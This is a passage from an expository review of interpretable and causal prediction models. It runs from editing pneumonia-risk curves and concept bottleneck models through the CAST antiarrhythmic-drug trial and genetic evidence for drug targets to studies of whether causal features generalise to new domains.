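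Caruana and colleagues found milder versions of this problem. When they fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth functions, the broad trends stayed the same, but details such as the jumps in the age curve disappeared and accuracy fell to about the level of logistic regression. They also note that adding or removing a feature and refitting the model would change the remaining features' curves. An expert who approves a curve is therefore approving one of several possible descriptions, and which one they see may depend on the software.

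*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a variable for intensive treatment and refitting the model, which would then probably show that asthma by itself increases the risk. That could work if the data included asthma patients with and without intensive treatment, but the 2019 review says that *all* the asthma patients received aggressive care. If so, there are no data on asthma patients under ordinary care. The effect of asthma would have to be estimated by comparing asthma patients in intensive care with other patients in intensive care, and assuming that the difference is the same elsewhere. The other patients were probably in intensive care because they were already very ill, whereas the asthma patients were there as a precaution, so asthma might still look protective.

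### Do people notice a large error?

Caruana concluded from the pneumonia case that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before it is safe to use. In a 2017 talk, he applied this even to a hypothetical model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95. He may be right that this is necessary, but people who can read a model may still miss its errors, and a few controlled experiments have tested whether they do.

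In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. All the participants saw models that worked identically, but the researchers varied whether they presented the model with few or many features and whether participants could see its workings.

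Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see its workings were less able to notice and correct it than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely reason is information overload.

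The result concerns errors in individual predictions, whereas the asthma rule was an error in the model itself. The participants were also not doctors judging patients, and specialists have more knowledge of their own field to check a model against. Still, participants got better at simulating the model and worse at recognising when it was wrong, and the case for expert checking tends to treat these as the same ability.

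If overload is the cause, larger models should make matters worse. The readmission model was fitted to data with 3,956 features for each patient and has 4,456 terms. Rather than examine every term, Caruana and colleagues examined the predictions for three patients, showing the six terms that contributed most to each. The predictions were easy to follow, and the model, fitted to patients from 2011 and 2012, did as well as boosted trees on patients from 2013. But a rule like the one about asthma could easily be among the terms that nobody examined.

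They suggest sorting the terms by importance, for instance by how much accuracy drops without each one. This helps a reader understand typical predictions, but it could put a term that is dangerous to a small group near the bottom of the list, because removing that term would barely affect overall accuracy. Sorting by the largest contribution a term makes to any patient's score, which they also mention, would be safer for finding such terms.

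### Editing the curves

Someone who finds an error in an additive model can fix it directly. Each curve averages to zero over the training patients, so she can delete one without shifting the average prediction or changing the other curves. With a neural network, she could remove the asthma feature and retrain, but the new network might reproduce part of asthma's effect through wheezing or chronic lung disease.

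*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for making such edits by hand and uses the pneumonia model as an example. In that version, the predicted likelihood of dying rises by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The user smooths out the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87 and deletes the effect of asthma. The tool's developers call the second edit conservative, because the asthma score should arguably be positive.

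With an asthma score of zero, the model treats asthma patients like everyone else, although their risk without intensive care is higher. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the score as positive, but she has no data from which to work out how positive it should be. In the invented example, the correct score is +0.81. She can't test her edit in the usual way either, because the held-out asthma patients also received intensive care, so moving the score closer to the correct value would make the model look less accurate.

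Smoothing the age curve is even more doubtful. The edit improves the model if the jump is an artefact, but if doctors treat people over 85 differently, it hides that difference in care. The developers say that finding the true effect of age requires further causal experiments and analysis.

### Correcting the steps in between

Additive models need features that already mean something, such as age or temperature. For images, there are *concept bottleneck models*, in which a neural network first predicts named features of the image, called concepts, and a simpler part then predicts the answer from these. An expert who sees that the network has got a concept wrong can correct it, which changes the answer. She can do this without foreseeing how the model will behave, as long as she is present when somebody uses it.

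In the standard version, every concept affects the answer directly and none affects another. A reader of a model that predicts lung cancer from both smoking and coughing might therefore wrongly conclude that suppressing a cough reduces the risk of cancer. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) instead arranges the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, so that correcting one also updates everything that depends on it. On a dataset of celebrity faces, seven corrections raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, a gain the standard models matched only after every concept was corrected. Before any corrections, the graph models were one or two percentage points less accurate than a black box.

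The graph also allows a small formal verification. If a user fixes every variable through which A affects B, then A provably has no further influence on B within the model. In the experiments, the remaining influence was exactly zero, while the same procedure left almost all of the influence in place in standard concept models. This is valuable for someone who wants to make sure that a model ignores a person's sex.

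But the proof is about the model, and Dominici and colleagues state that the graph need not match the causes in the world. In their example, a model predicts heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking, although in reality smoking causes lung cancer. In the face data, changing a person's lipstick attribute to "on" in the model also switched on "heavy makeup" and "attractive". These attributes tend to appear together in celebrity photographs, but the association doesn't show what putting on lipstick would change.

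De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, also try to make a model's causal links match those in the world. Their program derives a partial graph from data, then asks a large language model, supplied with relevant documents, to settle the direction of doubtful links or remove them. The language model therefore does part of the expert's job. They tested this on datasets generated from known graphs. For one with 17 true links, the standard concept model's graph had 23 wrong links, the graph from data alone had 17, and the graph after consulting the language model had 7. For a severe-weather model with 66 true links, consulting the language model did not help, and 22 links stayed wrong.

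The models' accuracy was almost the same despite these differences. On the dataset with 17 links, the standard model, with 23 wrong links, predicted the target correctly 65.4% of the time, and the new model, with 7 wrong links, did so 65.3% of the time.

De Felice and colleagues also tested models under a distribution shift. They trained the models to judge whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using images in which all the odd digits were green, then tested them on images in which all the even digits were green. Every model failed, including the new one, even though its graph correctly contained no link from colour to oddness. The network that reads the images had learned the colour pattern before the graph was applied. When the researchers supplied the true digit, the new model's accuracy rose to about 90%, more than any other model's. This shows that the readable part of the model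 was sound, but supplying the digit isn't a practical fix because it requires already knowing the answer.

Correcting a model's concepts can also fail to restore its accuracy. Many recent concept models let extra information from the image bypass the concepts, because the named concepts are rarely enough for an accurate answer. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that this bypass reduces accuracy under distribution shift. When they added subtle random noise to the images, such models stayed significantly less accurate than on clean images even after every concept had been corrected, because the bypass still carried the distorted information. Models without a bypass were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones once all the concepts were correct, but they did worse where the list of concepts was incomplete.

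Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues address this by shrinking the bypass when the network is uncertain. For each concept, the model adds an image-dependent term to a fixed representation. This term is multiplied by 1 − H, where H measures the uncertainty of the concept prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network can't tell whether an X-ray shows a certain feature, H is near 1 and the extra term almost vanishes, so the expert's correction takes full effect. They report better accuracy with this design on both familiar and shifted images.

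In all three sets of experiments, the corrections came from the datasets' own labels, so the simulated expert was never wrong, tired or overloaded, unlike the people in the experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The remedy for the bypass also works only if the network becomes less certain when conditions change. This happened with random noise, but a network whose green training digits were all odd may be quite certain that a green 4 is odd, which would leave the bypass open.

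## Antiarrhythmic drugs: a causal chain experts accepted and a trial refuted

The pneumonia model contained only correlations and left out treatment. But in the 1980s, heart specialists had an explicitly causal account of sudden death after a heart attack. Anyone could read it, and it guided many doctors' prescriptions until a trial tested it.

### The chain

A person who survives a heart attack may die suddenly months later because the heart's rhythm breaks down. Many survivors also have *ventricular premature beats*, extra heartbeats that start in the main pumping chambers and often go unnoticed. Specialists reasoned like this:

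- Extra beats after a heart attack lead to sudden death.
- Certain drugs suppress extra beats.
- So these drugs prevent sudden death.

Good evidence showed that extra beats predict death. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes studies in which patients with more frequent and more severe extra beats had a higher risk of dying. The risk was independent of their *ejection fraction*, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, so the extra beats were not just a sign of a weak heart. The evidence that drugs suppress extra beats was even better, because a doctor can count the beats on a portable recorder before and after prescribing.

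There was almost no direct evidence for the conclusion. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to show whether suppressing the beats helped patients. Doctors still often treated extra beats with such drugs, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The causal chain was plausible because extra beats and sudden death both involve faults in the heart's rhythm, and a patient's recording visibly improved on the drug. Marketing also contributed. Maloney writes that advertisements for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, played down their known tendency to cause rhythm disturbances. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, though some of them had different rhythm disorders.

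Not everyone was convinced. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded a large placebo-controlled trial, which would have been hard to justify if the answer had been obvious.

### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

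The investigators first gave each patient the drugs openly, to find one that suppressed the patient's extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. This gave the causal chain its best chance of holding, because a bad result could not be blamed on drugs that had failed to suppress the beats. Randomisation also made the groups alike, on average, in everything else that affects survival, including things nobody had measured.

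In April 1989, an independent safety board reviewed the results for encainide and flecainide and found, to its surprise, that more patients were dying on the drugs than on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial after an average follow-up of ten months. The table also includes the final 1991 count, with total deaths taken from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991).

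| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, 1989 | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| All deaths, 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 2.4 |
| Arrhythmic deaths, 1991 | 43 of 755 (5.7%) | 16 of 743 (2.2%) | 2.6 |

The *relative risk* is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo. For all deaths in 1991, it is (63/755) / (26/743) = 2.4. There was one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the 1989 figure of 2.5 runs from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a poor explanation.

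Moricizine had shown no significant difference by then, so the investigators continued testing it. They also changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped this part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

### The missing arrow

The model that specialists had accepted was a single line:

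```
drug --> extra beats --> sudden death
```

A graph that fits the trial needs at least one more arrow, from the drug to death by a route that bypasses the extra beats. It probably also needs a common cause:

```
             damaged heart muscle
              |                |
              v                v
drug --> extra beats -?-> sudden death
 |                             ^
 +-----------------------------+
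```

Heart damage could explain the association even if extra beats did not cause deaths. Suppose that 30% of survivors have badly damaged hearts, and that 10% of this group die within a year and 80% have frequent extra beats. Among the other survivors, 2% die within a year and 20% have frequent extra beats. Then 7.1% of the patients with frequent extra beats die, against 2.8% of the rest, even though the beats have no effect in this example. A drug that removed every extra beat would save nobody. Adjusting for ejection fraction would shrink the gap but not close it, unless ejection fraction captured all the relevant damage. When researchers call something an "independent risk factor", they mean that the association remains after such adjustments, not that removing the factor would help.

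The trial does not show whether extra beats contribute to sudden death, because it measured only the drugs' total effect on mortality, through suppressing the beats and through the other route. The drugs raised mortality by 4.8 percentage points. If suppressing the beats had no effect, the other route accounts for all 4.8 points. If suppression prevented every arrhythmic death that would have happened on placebo (2.2 points), the other route added about 7.0. There is a hint in Maloney's report that beta-blockers, an older class of heart drug, improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

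Extra beats served here as a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about because it responds sooner and can be studied in fewer patients. A surrogate is a safe basis for judging a drug if the drug affects the real outcome only through the surrogate. Whether this holds depends on the drug as much as on the surrogate, so a surrogate that works for one drug may be misleading for another.

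By the four conditions, the chain was readable, and its claim that the drugs suppress extra beats was correct. But specialists had mistaken the association between extra beats and death for a mechanism, and they had left out a route from the drug to death. The association was also not invariant under treatment. It would have held in new data from untreated patients, just as the river gauge predicts the river well until someone bends the needle.

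### What the specialists already knew

Experts already knew about the missing arrow. When the Food and Drug Administration approved encainide and flecainide, it told doctors to weigh the benefits against the drugs' recognised ability to make rhythm problems worse. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* mentions safety data from 1980 and 1985 that linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in people with heart disease. A cardiologist asked whether these drugs could kill someone would have said yes. The argument left out this known danger, much as the aviation argument left out the fact, known to everyone in the field, that crews obey controllers.

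However, drawing the arrow would not have settled the question, because a graph with one route that might save lives and another that causes deaths does not show which effect is larger. Specialists could reasonably have guessed that the benefit would be larger, and Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death. Somebody had to measure the net effect, which a randomised trial does without anyone having to list the routes.

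The trial did not show which causal route experts had missed. Maloney suggested that the drugs might turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more vulnerable when its blood supply fails. But the investigators' final report found no difference between the drug and placebo groups in non-fatal events, including new heart attacks and non-lethal rhythm disturbances. Besides more arrhythmic deaths, the drug group had more deaths from shock after a new heart attack, 11 against 3 on placebo. This suggests that the drugs made such events deadlier rather than more common, but the investigators concluded that the mechanism was unknown.

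Doctors then had to decide how far the trial's result generalised. The *Preliminary report* says that nobody knew whether it applied to other patients. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. The review adds that only 19% of the trial's patients had had a catheter procedure to open their arteries, and another 19% had had bypass surgery. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also objects to extending the warning. The caution was understandable after so many deaths, but it was another untested prediction about new conditions.

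### Genes as a test of the target

Causal reasoning can still be useful in drug development despite CAST, and causal evidence from human genetics has a much better record. Some people inherit gene variants that make a particular protein more or less active. If these people get a disease less often, a drug that changes the protein in the same way may prevent or treat that disease. For example, people with rare mutations in the gene PCSK9 have extremely low cholesterol and much less coronary artery disease, and companies used this observation to develop drugs that were later approved.

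This evidence avoids some of the problems with extra beats. The disease cannot have caused the variant, and no doctor chose who would carry it. Carriers have also lived with all the effects of the altered protein, including those that arise by routes no expert has thought of. But the evidence concerns the protein and not the drug, which may also act on other proteins. A small lifelong change may also have different effects from a large one that starts at sixty.

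Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated how much such evidence helps. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000, and compared them with 81,939 pairs of a gene and a trait from genetic studies. A programme counted as genetically supported if its target's gene was associated with the same disease or one sufficiently similar, scoring at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 7.3% of the pairs qualified. The *relative success* is then:

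(share of supported programmes that get from first human trials to launch) / (the same share for unsupported programmes)

The result was 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 3.0. It was 3.7 for genes known to cause inherited disorders, where there is least doubt about which gene is responsible.

Most programmes with genetic support still fail. About 10% of all clinical programmes end in approval. If 7% of all programmes have genetic support and these are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the rest, about 23% of supported programmes succeed, compared with 9% of unsupported ones. Minikel and colleagues counted 560 supported pairs that were no longer in development. Genetic support is therefore a good reason to prefer one target over another, but it is not enough for an expert to predict that a particular drug will work.

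### How solid is the figure?

The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?*, a 2026 blog post, found duplicate entries and odd matches in the data. The similarity score counts melanoma and a tumour of the adrenal gland as a match, but not heart attack and acute coronary syndrome. As a result, PCSK9 drugs for acute coronary syndrome count as unsupported. The analysis also ignores direction, so a drug that blocks a protein can count as supported even if the genetics suggest that blocking it does harm. These errors probably blur the difference between supported and unsupported drugs, so the true advantage could be larger.

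A more serious problem is that researchers found most of the genetic support only after the drug programmes had started. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* concludes from earlier studies of this type that it remains unclear how much using genetic evidence to choose targets would raise future success rates.

Newer estimates range from 1.5 to 4.8. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the 2.6 with their own software. Replacing the commercial database with one well-curated public source of trial data gave 2.9, but a broad pool of public sources gave only 1.5. The choice of trial data affected the result much more than the choice of genetic data. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, report a relative success of 4.8 for a favourable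 subgroup, in which the variant alters the protein and the gene is linked to diseases in two to five areas of medicine. Picking the best subgroup of past programmes tends to overstate its relative success, so 4.8 may not hold for new ones. Tsepilov and colleagues also found that genes linked to many diseases turn up more often in programmes that companies stopped for safety reasons.

*Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of deciding which gene a variant acts through. This is often uncertain because around 90% of the variants lie in DNA that does not code for proteins. The crudest method picks the nearest gene. The odds of approval for targets chosen this way were 3.8 times those for other targets in the same regions of the genome. A method with a better causal rationale picks a gene if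 the variant that affects the disease also appears to change how active that gene is. Its odds ratio was 0.9, no better than chance. Where it disagreed with the nearest-gene method, only one of its 34 targets had led to an approved drug.

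## Sixteen prediction tasks: causal features against all features

In the drug data, a crude rule for picking genes did better than a method with a better causal rationale, and a broader test had a similar result. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that predict an outcome only from its causes with models that use all the available features. On all sixteen real prediction tasks, the models that used all the features did at least as well in the new setting. Yet many researchers expect a model that uses only causes to keep working in new places, and there is a mathematical argument for this.

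### Why causes should be the safe choice

The river from the first section illustrates the argument. Suppose a forecaster predicts the river's level as a × rain + b × gauge, and outside forces can set the rain and the gauge to any values without changing how rain raises the river. If b is not zero, a gauge stuck at an extreme value can make the error arbitrarily large, so b has to be zero. The error is then (1 − a) × rain plus the river's own random variation, so an extreme storm can also make it arbitrarily large unless a = 1. The error is therefore limited only if the forecaster uses the mechanism itself as the rule, predicting that the level equals the rain.

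In general, when a shift may alter anything except the outcome's own mechanism, a predictor that uses only the outcome's direct causes, and combines them as the true mechanism does, has the smallest worst-case error. This result assumes that the data include all the direct causes and that the new conditions differ from the old only through interventions on the features. It also covers only the worst case, and on the river the causal rule does much worse whenever the gauge works.

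### Finding causes by what stays the same

The result is only useful to someone who knows the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the same idea to find them. Their algorithm, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments and works like this:

1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit a linear model to all the data, then check whether its errors have the same average and the same spread in every environment. If they do not, reject the set.
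3. Output the features that belong to every set that passed.

Suppose that rainfall varies more in one valley than in another (variance 20 against 10), while the river's own variation is 10 and the gauge's is 1 in both. With plenty of data, the algorithm finds this:

| Features used | Error variance, valley A | Error variance, valley B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | Reject |
| Rain | 10 | 10 | Keep |
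| Gauge | 0.95 | 0.97 | Reject |
| Rain and gauge | 0.91 | 0.91 | Keep |

Rain is in both sets that passed and the gauge is in only one, so the output is rain. The user doesn't need to know what differs between the valleys.

If the test wrongly rejects a correct set at most 5% of the time, the algorithm's output contains only true causes at least 95% of the time. This is because the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time, and the algorithm keeps only features that appear in every passing set. The output may still miss some causes. With data from only one environment, even the empty set passes, so the output is empty.

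The guarantee depends on the outcome's own mechanism being the same in every environment. In the original river example, the river's own variation was 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the algorithm would reject every set, including rain. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends the method to survival times and applies it to seriously ill hospital patients, with each patient's number of illnesses as the environment. The model with all predictors was not invariant, and only cancer and age were in every set that passed. This is plausible, but it assumes that the number of illnesses affects survival only through the other recorded variables, which a doctor might dispute.

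### Carrying an effect to another population

Often people want to carry over the effect of a treatment, not a prediction. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers may transfer an effect measured in an experiment to a population where nobody can run the experiment. In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in the mix of some characteristic z, such as age, and the answer is the *transport formula*:

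P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

P refers to the population in the experiment and P\* to the new one, and do(x) means that somebody sets x from outside. The formula averages the experiment's results across age groups, weighting each group by its share of the new population.

Suppose a trial finds that a drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 in young patients and by 0.30 in old ones. In a city where 30% of patients are old, the average effect is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. In a city where 60% are old, it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22. The second city can calculate its average effect from a count of its patients by age, without running a trial.

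Suppose old patients in the second city already take another medicine that has most of the same effect, so the new drug raises their chance of recovery by only 0.10. The true average effect there is 0.10, but the formula still gives 0.22. The formula takes the effect within each age group from the first city, so neither the trial data nor the count of patients would reveal the error.

Pearl and Bareinboim have experts state such assumptions in a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with an extra arrow pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. If the only extra arrow points at age, the formula is valid. If the expert also draws one to recovery, she can learn from their procedure, before collecting any data, that the trial result does not determine the effect in the second city. So the calculation depends on her being right to leave out the arrow to recovery,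 which she has to justify from what she knows about the city. Pearl and Bareinboim say that causal assumptions can't be deduced from non-experimental data.

They still make a good case for writing the assumptions down. In their view, researchers usually "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing what might go wrong looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. But an expert check is meant to draw out that criticism. For example, a doctor in the second city who saw the diagram could point out the missing arrow.

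### The experiment

Nastl and Hardt wanted to know how often the assumptions behind causal prediction hold in ordinary data. Their sixteen tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and include predicting whether a person has diabetes, earns a high income, votes, or dies in hospital. Each dataset divides naturally into domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

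They sorted the features using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice:

- A feature is *causal* if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past.
- A feature is *arguably causal* if it is causal, or if it plausibly affects the outcome but the influence may also run the other way. Obesity is an example, since it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight.
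- A feature is *anti-causal* if the outcome almost certainly affects it and not the reverse. High blood pressure and heart disease are in this group.

The strict definition leaves very few features in some tasks:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
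| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |

For each set of features, the researchers trained many kinds of model, from boosted trees to neural networks, and chose the best settings using held-out data from the familiar domains. Then they measured accuracy in the new domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

### What they found

On all sixteen tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new domains, allowing for statistical error. The models with arguably causal features came next, and those with only causal features came last. On seven tasks the models with only causal features did little more than give the most common answer every time.

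Nastl and Hardt also tested whether models using causal features lose less accuracy when conditions change, even if they are less accurate everywhere. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the old domain to the new one with all features than with causal features. Causal features lost less on only one task, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the majority answer, which is very stable but of no use to a doctor.

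The most surprising result is that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that have them. In the familiar domains, the anti-causal features alone predicted no better than always giving the same answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Methods that look for causal structure automatically did not help. Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues) and four related methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where the researchers could run them. Invariant causal prediction selected any features as causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is surely a result.

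The models' accuracies in the new domain differed little in some tasks. For diabetes, they all lie within about one percentage point of each other, partly because most people don't have diabetes, so a model that always predicts "no diabetes" is usually right. For income, they span almost twenty points. The findings stayed the same when Nastl and Hardt used a measure of accuracy that weights both answers equally.

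Nastl and Hardt also tested whether their conclusion depended on how they had sorted the features. It held when they removed any one feature from the causal set, added any one to the arguably causal set, or tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The exception was the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where some subsets did better than the full set. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study. Perhaps the difficulty of a skill depends on whether the school has taught it yet, but Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result.

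### Mild shifts and stable symptoms

Nastl and Hardt think the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs, not that the theory is wrong. The remedy depends on which assumption fails.

One explanation is that the shifts were too mild to make causal features the better choice. In the river example, suppose a forecaster uses the rule that combines rain and gauge, with the weights for σ² = 10, and the gauge becomes less precise. The rule's error is (10 + 100v)/121, where v is the variance of the gauge's own error. This is 0.91 at v = 1 and reaches 10, the error of the causal rule, at v = 12. So the gauge's error variance has to grow more than twelvefold before ignoring the gauge is better. Doubling or tripling that variance is a real distribution shift, but the causal rule still has a much larger error.

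Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply directly to Nastl and Hardt with an example like this. They generate an outcome y from a causal feature x and a group of other features r:

y = ax + s(b · r) + random variation

In the training data s = 1. When s stays at 1 in the test data, the model with all features wins, and when s changes to −1 the model with only x wins. The formula also gives the point where they draw level, if x and r are independent. The full model's extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² and the causal model's to s², so the causal model wins only if s drops below one half. The other features must lose more than half their strength before it is worth discarding them. (As written, the equation lets r help to produce y, so this is an odd example of non-causal features. It would fit a cause whose effect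 reverses equally well.)

Machlanski and colleagues also re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, and found that many of the non-causal features had almost the same relationship with the outcome in every domain. A symptom, for example, is useful in a new hospital if the disease produces it there in the same way. According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), researchers who build clinical prediction models disagree about whether to use such effects as predictors. One recommended strategy uses only the causes of the outcome. Another uses the outcome's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of variables that makes all others redundant for predicting the outcome, which includes its direct effects.

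Nastl and Hardt observe that if two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, a model that gives the best possible prediction for each kind is also the best possible model in both domains. Standard methods come close to such predictions on ordinary tabular data, so training the best model on all features is a sensible default.

*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes an opposite case, in which a non-causal model had lower error than a causal one on familiar data but higher error after the correlations among the features changed. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods could help, because following the model's advice would itself cause a large shift. In their sixteen tasks, nobody acts on the predictions.

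### Missing causes, wrong labels and mechanisms that moved

The theory requires all the direct causes, but the causal sets in the study contain only recorded causes, as Machlanski and colleagues point out. Five features cannot include everything that affects whether a hospital patient dies. If an unrecorded cause varies between domains, the link between the recorded causes and the outcome can vary too.

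The labels may also be wrong. In the income task, place of birth and race count as causal, but their relationship with income differed greatly between domains. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled such features or missed an unmeasured common cause. They think the study shows that its causal assumptions failed, not that causal predictors generalise badly.

A third possibility is that the features are causes whose effects really differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of class size. Smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. They write that social scientists find this normal and that only machine learning researchers expect causal relationships to hold everywhere. Similarly, race could affect income more in one state than in another because employers, laws and schools differ.

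The full mechanism, with employers, laws and schools among its inputs, may be the same in both states. But if we say that any relationship that shifts wasn't the full mechanism, the claim that causal mechanisms are invariant becomes almost impossible to refute. That claim also doesn't help an expert who has only the recorded features and has to decide in advance which relationships will hold. Nastl and Hardt made that judgement using the literature, and some of the features they were most confident about shifted the most. Their four to twenty features per task easily met the readability condition, and the problems were with the other three conditions.

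### A short list and a few cases

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, accept that invariant predictors often lose to plain training on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons. The available data usually do not show which features are invariant, and even the right invariant features may predict weakly where somebody wants to use them.

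They propose using expert knowledge to list candidate models instead of picking one. Suppose doctors want to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. They know one symptom looks different on the new skin tone, and are unsure whether another does. This leaves two candidates, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The doctors train both on the large old dataset, then use a few labelled cases from the new population to choose between them.

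For linear models, Kostin and colleagues worked out how many new cases this takes. The number is roughly

log(number of candidates) / (difference in error between the best candidate and the others)

and no algorithm can do fundamentally better, even with unlimited old data and only two candidates. Halving the difference doubles the number of cases. Large shifts make the candidates' errors very different, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot, which fits the results on the sixteen tasks. This is a practical use of an expert who is partly unsure. It does give up the hope of knowing beforehand, since somebody has to collect outcomes in the new conditions first.

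### A theorem about agents that adapt

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that seems to conflict with the study's result from the same year. Under the theorem, any agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An *agent* is anything that chooses a decision from what it observes, including a classifier, and its *regret* is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decision rule. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

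The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. In a simplified case, a town's flood controller can raise a barrier at a cost of 1, and a flood without the barrier costs 10, so it should raise the barrier when the chance of a flood is above 0.1. We don't know the probability q that heavy rain causes a flood. We tell the controller that there will be heavy rain with probability p, and that otherwise engineers will hold the river low. The chance of a flood is then p × q. We raise p step by step and find that the controller starts to raise the barrier at p = 0.25. If its decisions are optimal, then 0.25 × q = 0.1, so q = 0.4.

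If the controller is only nearly optimal, with a regret of up to 0.1, the same switching point shows only that q is between 0.36 and 0.44. Richens and Everitt prove that, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. They use many such mixtures of interventions to recover the whole causal graph behind the outcome, including variables that the agent never observes. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make decisions with low regret under these shifts.

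The results on the sixteen tasks are compatible with the theorem because its condition is much stronger than anything tested there. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in its environment, and it is allowed to know which intervention has happened. In each task, the models faced a given new domain without being told what had changed.

The theorem also concerns what an agent must know, not which features it should use. A controller that knows the causal structure of the river will use the gauge while it works and ignore it when told that it is stuck. Nastl and Hardt tested a much cruder policy when they kept only the causal features, which is like discarding the gauge from the start. So a causal model can be essential for handling every shift but a poor guide to choosing features for one mild shift.

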